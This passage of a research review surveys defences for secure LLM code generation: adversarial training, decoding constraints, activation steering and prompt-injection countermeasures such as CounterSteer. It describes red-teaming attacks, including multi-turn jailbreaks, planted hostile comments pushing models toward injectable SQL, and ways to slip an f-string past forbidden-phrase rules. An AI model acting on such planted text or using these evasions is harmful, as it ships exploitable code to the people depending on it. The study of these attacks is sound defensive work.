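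Liu and colleagues tested PurpCode-32B by replaying 1,000 conversations that student teams had written against an earlier version with eight billion parameters. The attack was not adaptive, because the attackers' later messages could not respond to anything the larger model wrote. This favours PurpCode-32B's absolute results, but the other models had a similar advantage, since nobody had written the conversations to exploit their weaknesses.

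PurpCode was less resistant to attacks that adapted during a conversation than to disguised single-turn requests. ActorAttack, the multi-turn method that RedCoder outperformed, tried to obtain help with malicious activity. PurpCode-32B resisted 87.8 per cent of its attempts, compared with 95.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. PurpCode resisted between 93.9 and 99.6 per cent of the single-turn requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from using only single-turn prompts in reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that robustness depends on the training set.

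### The result in Amazon's competition

The student conversations came from the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which COMET also competed. The contest had five attacking and five defending teams. In each tournament, an attacking team could probe a defended model in 200 conversations of up to five turns, then submit up to 200 new ones for scoring. Attackers could therefore adapt to a model before the scored attempts, as a determined user of a public assistant could.

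The University of Illinois team behind PurpCode won the defending track. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025), its assistant used an eight-billion-parameter model provided by Amazon, so the team did not win with the published 32-billion-parameter model.

In Czech Technical University's *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals*, a member of the second-placed team explained that the finals added human judges. Amazon had not released detailed scores at the time of the interview, and the runner-up could not tell where the winning model had done better. PurpCode's victory shows that its approach competed well against other trained defences under live attack. Without the scores, it is unclear how much of that success came from resisting adversarial prompts, and how much from the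 quality of the ordinary answers or from other safeguards around the model.

### Risky tasks and trained reviewers

More recent training for secure code has concentrated on tasks in which a model is likely to introduce a flaw. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) present one such method, SecCoderX, in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They took real vulnerable functions, had a language model describe several projects in which each flaw could arise, and wrote a request to fit each project. The resulting 24,000 prompts cover 24 CWEs and five languages. They describe the process as adversarial, but the prompts contain no arguments for insecure code, and the stated goal is to reduce such code "under non-adversarial prompts".

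SecCoderX scores answers with a separate eight-billion-parameter model trained to detect vulnerabilities, and tells it which CWE to look for. The reward also depends on how closely a program's length and structure match what the original model wrote for the same request:

r = format + security + length + security · length · (1 + structure)

A properly formatted answer scores 1 and a secure one scores 2. The length score is 1 for a similar length and −2 when more than half the code is gone. In total, a secure program of similar length with a structural similarity of 0.8 receives 7.6, a vulnerable one of similar length receives 2, and a secure but nearly empty one with a similarity of 0.1 receives −3.4. Unlike PurpCode's reward, this one gives a model less for avoiding a security task by writing almost nothing than for writing vulnerable code.

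SecCoderX protected functionality better than SafeCoder. Wu, Du and colleagues gave each secure program credit for the share of unit tests it passed and gave vulnerable programs none. On CWEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 32.9 per cent without steering, 34.3 per cent with SecCoderX and 16.0 per cent with SafeCoder. But SecCoderX slightly lowered CodeLlama-7B's score, from 19.0 to 18.1 per cent.

The same reward could be used for adversarial training by adding overriding comments to the requests. The comparison program would have to come from the plain request, because the original model's answer to a hostile request might already lack the check. An attacker could then search for comments that lower the reward, which would supply the inner maximization step of adversarial training. Wu, Du and colleagues did not test this.

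Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, did train against a changing attacker, but their defender reviews code and does not write it. The attacker edits a real application and has to complete a development task while hiding a flaw of a given type. It earns nothing unless the edited program builds, passes its tests and completes the task, and an actual exploit then works against it. Its reward on a vulnerable edit is

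R = F · (1 − q)

where F is 1 if the edit meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise, and q measures how confidently the reviewers identified the problem. This rewards working, exploitable code directly, which few of the attacks described earlier did.

The trained reviewer reached 64.8 per cent balanced accuracy on four unfamiliar applications, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Ordinary security fine-tuning reached 59.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 60.4 per cent without further training. Pahwa and colleagues used four attackers and four reviewers because a single pair tended to settle on one strategy, much as OpenAI found with a single defender. They also warn that a reviewer's training score can rise simply because the attacker has stopped improving. Developers who train a code generator this way would therefore need to test it on outside attackers too.

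### Steering built into pretraining

Adversarial training tries to make a finished model respond correctly to hostile text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, instead built a model in which the text has less influence over the steering from the start. They begin with the observation that an ordinary language model guesses from its context what kind of text it is continuing. If *f* is the kind of text, the model's prediction is

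P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | context, f) · P(f | context)

Anyone who can write part of the context can change the last factor. Suppose a model writes the safe customer lookup with probability 0.95 when it continues careful code and 0.30 when it continues careless code. If the context makes careful code 90 per cent likely, the model writes the safe lookup with probability of about 0.89. If a few sloppy comments reduce that 90 per cent to 40, the probability of the safe lookup falls to 0.56. If the provider could set *f* to "careful" directly, the probability would stay at 0.95, as long as the comments did not also change how likely the model is to write the safe lookup when it continues careful code.

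Castillo and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives *f* through a separate component that the text-writing part can read but can't change. The signals come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits another model's internal activity into features, many of them recognisable topics or styles. The researchers grouped these features into 844 units and labelled each stretch of the training text with units that were present or absent. They also spliced documents together, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next and strengthened the training incentive to use the signals.

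SVEN and Mancelle-3B both use steering signals other than words. SVEN's prefix shares attention with the prompt, whereas Mancelle-3B processes its signals in a separate attention step, so a long prompt should not dilute them in the same way.

The tests used general text concepts. In the strongest black-box attack, a second model learned over 40 training steps to write a short addition to the user's request that would remove the concept from the reply without making it less fluent. The attack broke up to 95 per cent of steered concepts in the baselines, which included ordinary prompting and concept-specific fine-tuning on other models. In Mancelle-3B it broke 2 of 37 concepts, and 1 of 33 when the researchers set the signals from a one-sentence description instead of example texts.

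The model's extra training on steered conversations does not explain the difference. Castillo and colleagues gave a similar model, Pythia-2.8B, the same conversations with the steering instruction in the prompt, and the attacker broke 21 of 47 concepts. They also ran an attack that optimised vectors instead of words, and Mancelle-3B kept 81 per cent of its concept score. But an attacker who could write directly into its internal layers removed most of the steering. That attack is possible for someone running a published model, but not for an ordinary user of a hosted one.

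This result could carry over to code security only if the signals represented security. The 844 units come from educational web pages, and a unit for "text about input validation" differs from one for a query that uses a placeholder. The signal also covers roughly 256 tokens, whereas the safety of the customer lookup depends on one line. A developer would probably need labels from exploits or security tests, attached to much smaller pieces of code.

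The steering would also have to produce correct code, not just code that looks right. In these tests, a language model judged how strongly a concept was present in the reply. A program can contain references to validation, and even a validation function, without stopping an injection.

A model trained to resist added instructions would also have to resist poisoned code. Mancelle-3B's writing component reads the whole context, so it could copy an unsafe function from a knowledge base even when the signal steers it towards secure code. None of the attacks planted such a function or renamed a variable.

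Finally, the method would have to work in a model that programs well. Mancelle-3B solved 14.0 per cent of HumanEval, close to the 15.2 per cent of the similar Pythia model but far below the 68.9 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on much more data. Unlike SVEN's prefix, the method also can't be added to an existing model. The provider has to label the training text and pretrain the model again, and Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to pretrain without repeating any would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

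## Control during generation: decoding constraints and activation steering

Decoding constraints are rules in the program that picks the model's tokens. In activation steering, the provider adds a vector to the model's internal activations. A comment in a prompt can contradict security advice in the same prompt, but it can't remove the rules or the vector, so an attacker should find these controls harder to override than written advice. Hostile text still affects them indirectly, because it changes the probabilities that the rules filter and the activations to which the vector is added.

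### Required and forbidden phrases

In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues left the model unchanged and altered how a program is drawn from it. Ordinary decoding draws a program *y* from the probabilities that the model computes for a prompt *x*. Constrained decoding adds conditions:

draw y from P(y | x), subject to y satisfying φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_C

Each φ is a phrase that the code must contain or must not contain. Other researchers had already blocked risky keywords in smart contracts, and Fu and colleagues added required phrases. For a program that reads a YAML file, the constraints require the safe loading function and forbid the ordinary one. For a C function that reads from an array, the required phrase is a template for a bounds check, filled in with the names of the index and the array size from the prompt. Some rules are crude, such as one that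 forbids the word "buffer" to guard against the use of freed memory.

The researchers wrote such rules by hand for the 91 prompts of their benchmark, CodeGuard+, which covers 34 CWEs in Python and C/C++. They estimate that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing them.

Their main decoding method, constrained beam sampling, builds the program from left to right:

1. The decoder holds 25 unfinished versions of the program.
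2. It extends them with sampled tokens, but leaves out any token that might lead to a forbidden phrase.
3. It makes further versions by inserting the next token of a required phrase, however improbable the model finds it.
4. It keeps 25 likely versions, including some at each stage of completing the required phrases.

The other method adapts MuCoLa, a technique for ordinary text that revises all the tokens of a draft together. It looks for a program with a low value of

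−log P(y | x) + Σ λᵢ · vᵢ(y)

where vᵢ is positive when the draft breaks constraint *i*, and the weight λᵢ grows for as long as it does. An unfinished program may simply not have reached its input check yet, so judging a complete draft has an obvious appeal.

The table gives the secure-and-functional rate for constrained beam sampling. A program counted as secure only if neither of two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, flagged it.

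| Model | Ordinary sampling | Beam sampling | Beam sampling with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 26.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN | 29.1% | 36.3% | 46.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 43.6% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.5% | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 46.5% | 46.6% | 58.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 44.5% | 49.0% | 60.9% |

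Beam sampling raised the rate for six of the seven models, even though it does not target security. The effect of the constraints is therefore the difference between the last two columns, which ranges from about 9 to 17 points. Six of the constrained models also scored higher than GPT-4, which reached 47.5 per cent without constraints, but their constraints relied on someone knowing which flaw each prompt was likely to produce.

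The last column also has a more favourable denominator, because it counts only programs that met the constraints. The decoder could make up to 100 attempts per prompt to produce ten such programs, and a prompt for which it produced none scored zero. The constraints also made the larger models less likely to produce working programs. With CodeLlama-34B, 69.8 per cent of programs worked, compared with 81.7 per cent for plain beam sampling.

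On StarCoder2-3B, the only model it was tested on, MuCoLa produced working programs 46.1 per cent of the time, compared with 77.6 per cent for beam sampling. It had difficulty with long phrases and with small differences in punctuation, such as between a round and a square bracket.

### What a rule guarantees for the customer lookup

For their database prompts, Fu and colleagues forbid four phrases: a plus sign followed by the user's variable, the same variable passed to Python's format function, the variable after a percent sign, and a placeholder inside quotation marks. A model therefore can't complete the customer lookup by joining strings with "+ email". The decoder gives that continuation a probability of zero, even if a planted comment, a persona or a poisoned example has raised the model's own probability for it to 0.999.

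The rules don't cover every way to write the same flaw. Python has a shorter notation, the f-string, which puts a variable directly inside a piece of text:

```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '{email}'")
```

This line is as open to injection as the one with the plus sign, but it contains none of the four phrases. A program could also evade the rule by copying the address into a variable with another name and joining that to the query, because the rule looks for the name in the prompt.

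Hostile text can therefore still influence which remaining form the model chooses. Suppose the model has three ways to write the query, and the decoder redistributes the probability of a forbidden form among the others in proportion to their original probabilities. The probabilities below are invented.

| Form of the query | Ordinary prompt | With the rule | Hostile comment | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
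| Joined with a plus sign | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| f-string | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Safe placeholder | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The guarantee holds in both cases because the plus sign never appears, but the hostile comment lowers the chance of a safe query from 60 to 17 per cent. Forbidding f-strings as well would leave only the placeholder in this example, but real code has more alternatives, such as an unsafe helper function elsewhere in the project. An attacker who knows which constructs are forbidden can plant a comment recommending an unsafe alternative.

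Generated code can include a required phrase in the wrong place. For example, a check that memory was successfully allocated is useless if it comes after the program has used the memory. A constraint that matches text may even accept the phrase in a comment or in code that never runs.

Fu and colleagues' results show that insecure code can satisfy an incomplete specification even without an attack. With constraints, 61.1 per cent of CodeGen's programs worked and 51.3 per cent both worked and were secure, so about one in six working programs still had a detectable security flaw. For the other models, 13 to 22 per cent of working programs did.

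Package names suit a hard rule better, because a company can list every package it permits. If the decoder could write only those names in import statements, ImportSnare's planted documentation could not put the attacker's package there. Fu and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would also need to cover the other ways a program can load a package.

### Why strong context can outweigh a bias

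A provider can also make some tokens less likely without forbidding them. A soft bias adds a number b to the score of each token *v* before the model's scores become probabilities, which has the effect

P′(v) = P(v) · exp(b_v) / Σ P(u) · exp(b_u)

where the sum covers all possible tokens *u*. When two continuations compete, one with a bias of *b* and one without, the bias adds *b* to the log-odds of the favoured one. A ban corresponds to a bias of minus infinity.

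Suppose a model writes the safe lookup 60 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. A bias of 2 in favour of the safe continuation raises this to 2.41, or 92 per cent. INSEC's optimised comment lowered the log-odds of secure code by 2.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The same reduction here would leave the biased model at 0.15, or 54 per cent. Without the bias, the comment would lower the rate to 14 per cent. The bias therefore still helps a great deal, but a strong enough comment can cancel the improvement it made.

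Increasing the bias soon suppresses safe code too, because few tokens are always unsafe. A penalty of 6 on the plus sign would make queries built by string concatenation rare, but it would also divide the odds of a plus sign by about 400 in a line that adds two prices. MuCoLa's weighted penalties resemble a soft bias at the start of its search and become harder to outweigh as the weights grow.

### Finding a security direction in the activations

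Activation steering acts earlier, on the hidden states from which the model computes its probabilities. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, call their method SCS-Code. They show a model two programs for the same task, one secure and one insecure, labelled A and B, and ask it to choose. They then append each answer in turn and record the hidden state at a chosen layer. The secure program is A about half of the time, so that the letter itself averages out. The security direction is the average difference:

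v = mean(hidden state after the secure choice) − mean(hidden state after the insecure choice)

During generation, SCS-Code replaces each hidden state h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. About 50 pairs were enough to get a stable direction. The researchers chose the layer where adding the vector changed the most answers to the A-or-B question, which was layer 12 or 13 for most models.

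Wendlinger and colleagues also compared the security direction with the hidden states during code generation. In one example, a password function that used the outdated MD5 algorithm, the tokens' hidden states pointed most strongly away from security. They conclude that models are often aware of a flaw as they write it. A more cautious reading is that the hidden states contain information about the flaw, but that this information doesn't determine what the model writes.

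The table gives the secure-and-functional rate before and after steering. CWEval was not part of the test for the last two models.

| Model | CodeGuard+ | CWEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 52.8% → 60.3% | 16.8% → 20.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.1% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2% → 48.7% | 17.0% → 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% → 52.9% | 13.6% → 16.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% → 34.9% | – |
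| StarCoder2-7B | 45.5% → 46.4% | – |

The gains are modest but seem real. Random vectors of the same length left Llama 3.1 at 49.0 per cent on CodeGuard+. The Python-based direction also helped on CWEval, which covers four more languages.

On CodeGuard+, constrained decoding raised Llama 3.1 to 59.2 per cent, compared with 52.9 per cent for steering, and combining the two methods raised it to 61.6 per cent. On CWEval, steering did slightly better than constrained decoding, perhaps because Fu and colleagues wrote their rules for the prompts in CodeGuard+.

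Steering also scored far higher than SafeCoder on CodeLlama, with 48.2 per cent on CodeGuard+ against 25.5. For Mistral, the published comparison lists 49.0 per cent for SafeCoder and 42.2 for steering, but all four steering scores in that comparison are identical to those of unsteered CodeLlama, which suggests a copying error. Wendlinger and colleagues report 48.7 per cent for steered Mistral elsewhere, which makes the two methods almost level.

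### Steering for correctness as well

Steering a model toward security may also disrupt its ability to write working code. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) addresses this with DuoSteer, which adds separate vectors for security and correctness at individual attention heads. The paper's main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 1,024 of these heads across its layers.

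The security vectors come from pairs of safe and vulnerable answers, which the model produced when sampled repeatedly on the same coding tasks. The correctness vectors come from pairs in which both programs are safe but only one works. The full set has 9,342 security pairs for five types of flaw in Python.

They then compared two ways of choosing the heads. The first trains a probe on each head's output and picks the heads whose probes best distinguish safe code from vulnerable code. The second sets a head's output to zero and measures how far the model's preference for the safe program falls. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, so a head can contain security information that a probe can read without having much influence on the code. Heads from the second ranking generally gave a larger reduction in vulnerabilities.

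DuoSteer changes the output z of each chosen head to

z + α_s · v_safe / σ + α_c · v_correct / σ

where σ is the normal variation in that head's output. Heads chosen for only one purpose receive only that vector. The table gives the results for Llama on SecCodePLT, with one program for each of 51 to 70 tasks per flaw. CodeQL looked for vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 judged correctness.

| Type of flaw | Vulnerable programs | Correct programs |
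|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of data, such as pickle | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Access to files outside a folder | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |

The average reduction in vulnerable programs is about 26 points, and almost all of it comes from three of the five flaws. Yan and Yao chose the strengths and numbers of heads on the test tasks themselves. When they chose these settings on separate data, the results were similar for most flaws but slightly weaker overall.

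DuoSteer's strong result for unsafe loading also depends on always picking the most probable token. Yan and Yao score each result by multiplying the share of correct programs by the share without a detected flaw, which equals the share of programs that are both secure and functional only if the two properties are unrelated. DuoSteer raised this score for unsafe loading from 20.8 to 94.1 per cent when the model always picked the most probable token. With random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the score rose from 9.7 to 39.6 per cent, which is still a large gain but leaves the problem far from solved.

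On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same score rose for all five flaws, by between 5 and 20 points.

### Evidence under attack

Neither Wendlinger and colleagues nor Yan and Yao tested their steered models with overriding prompts, personas or poisoned context. Fu and colleagues also used only ordinary prompts. Yan and Yao had suitable prompts, because they built part of their data with ones that asked for a named vulnerability. They used these to help find influential heads, but did not run the finished DuoSteer on them.

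Wendlinger and colleagues came closest to stress-testing constrained decoding when they reversed their security vector to push a model towards insecure code. When the output did not meet the constraints, the decoder returned no code. They see this as a weakness of the method, since checking for certain words is weak evidence of security on new tasks. For a provider worried about an attack, however, an empty answer is better than a hidden flaw. They do not report how often the decoder returned no code.

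Work on prompt injection provides more direct evidence. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) looks for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes cases where it follows a planted instruction from cases where it does not. The defence subtracts this direction from the activations at every token of a tool's output as the model reads it. The subtraction is always on, so there is no detector for an attacker to evade.

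In held-out tests on five open models, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 21–100 per cent to 0–17 per cent. The models kept at least 93 per cent of their usefulness on ordinary tasks, although they sometimes lost more when they had to reason about the altered text. Russinovich also tested adaptive attacks. One attacker's success rate fell from 67 to 17.5 per cent on one model and from 73 to 18.8 per cent on another. An attacker who had the exact vector and could optimise text against the defended model's internals succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases.

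These results are good evidence that a fixed change to activations can withstand text written to defeat it. They don't show that the same would hold for steering a model towards secure code, because CounterSteer has the same limits as DefensiveToken. It needs a boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and it targets only planted instructions, not the user's own request.

CounterSteer's main weakness is that it only partly resisted attacks in which the agent makes a legitimate call but fills in a value that the attacker chose. Russinovich could read the decision to use that value from the activations while the model was writing it, but not at the earlier points tested. These attacks are the closest case to a subtle security flaw, such as a short encryption key in an otherwise normal program. Sternfeld and colleagues suggested that models choose such values only when they reach them.

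Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, compared steering with prompting when a system prompt contradicts both. To stop competitors from training cheap copies of a model on its answers, they make the model write in an awkward style for users suspected of copying it. One version uses a prompt to request dense jargon, and another uses a vector to push the model's activations towards it. When they added a system prompt that forbade jargon and required plain English, the prompted model switched to plain English, but the steered model continued to use jargon.

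Secure coding lacks this comparison, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay show only one answer from each version and give no success rate. The unsteered answer calculates a babysitter's pay. The steered answer, as far as its vocabulary can be understood, is about saving for a wallet, and it stops before reaching a result. The example shows that the style survived, but not that the model could still do the task.

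Style is also an easier target than security. A model can miss several chances to use jargon without losing the effect, but one wrong line is enough to make the customer lookup insecure. Elsewhere in the same study, steering the model more strongly towards an informal style led it to round a number too early and answer $9.96 instead of $10. Such an error would matter more in a program than in prose.

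### The prompt changes activations too

The main objection to treating activation steering as control outside the prompt is that a model computes its activations from the prompt, so hostile text can shift them in the same places as steering. Russinovich describes how planted instructions shift the hidden states towards those of a user's request. CounterSteer shifts them back by a fixed amount, but an adaptive search found some blandly worded instructions that still worked.

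One of Yan and Yao's findings seems to answer the objection. They added a list of security pitfalls to the prompt and measured how the output of the most influential head for each flaw changed. The change was almost perpendicular to DuoSteer's security vector, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.02 for every flaw. If prompts and steering move activations in different directions, a hostile comment might be unable to undo the steering.

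The measurement covers only one head per flaw, and only prompts for which the advice had turned a vulnerable program into a safe one. Yan and Yao did not measure the effect of hostile text. Each head's output also has 128 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are usually close to perpendicular anyway.

More importantly, perpendicular changes can still have opposite effects on the code. Imagine that a model's log-odds of writing the safe query are the sum of two activations. Steering adds 2 to the first activation, and a hostile comment subtracts 3 from the second:

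- steering: (2, 0)
- comment: (0, −3)
- total effect on the log-odds: 2 − 3 = −1

The comment more than cancels the steering, even though the two changes are exactly perpendicular. A model that starts at 60 per cent would write the safe query 92 per cent of the time with steering alone, 7 per cent with the comment alone and 36 per cent with both. In this simple case, activation steering behaves just like a soft bias.

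In real networks, the two changes can affect each other in later layers. When Yan and Yao used DuoSteer together with the list of pitfalls, the vulnerability rate for unsafe loading stayed low, at 2.0 per cent. But their combined score fell from 94.1 to 52.6 per cent, so only about 54 per cent of the programs were still correct. Steering settings that work well on their own can fail when text is added to the prompt, even if that text is meant to help.

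SCS-Code may have an advantage here because it adds its vector while the model reads the prompt as well as while it writes, so it also changes the hidden states of a hostile comment. CounterSteer relies on a change at the reading stage to weaken planted instructions. It is unknown whether a general security vector would similarly weaken the effect of bad programming advice. Castillo and colleagues went further and trained their model from the start to receive its steering signal through a separate component.

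A provider can't counter hostile text simply by increasing the steering strength. In Wendlinger and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1, a strength of 1 gave the highest rate of code that was both secure and functional, 52.9 per cent. At a strength of 3, the rate was 48.4 per cent, slightly below that of the unsteered model.
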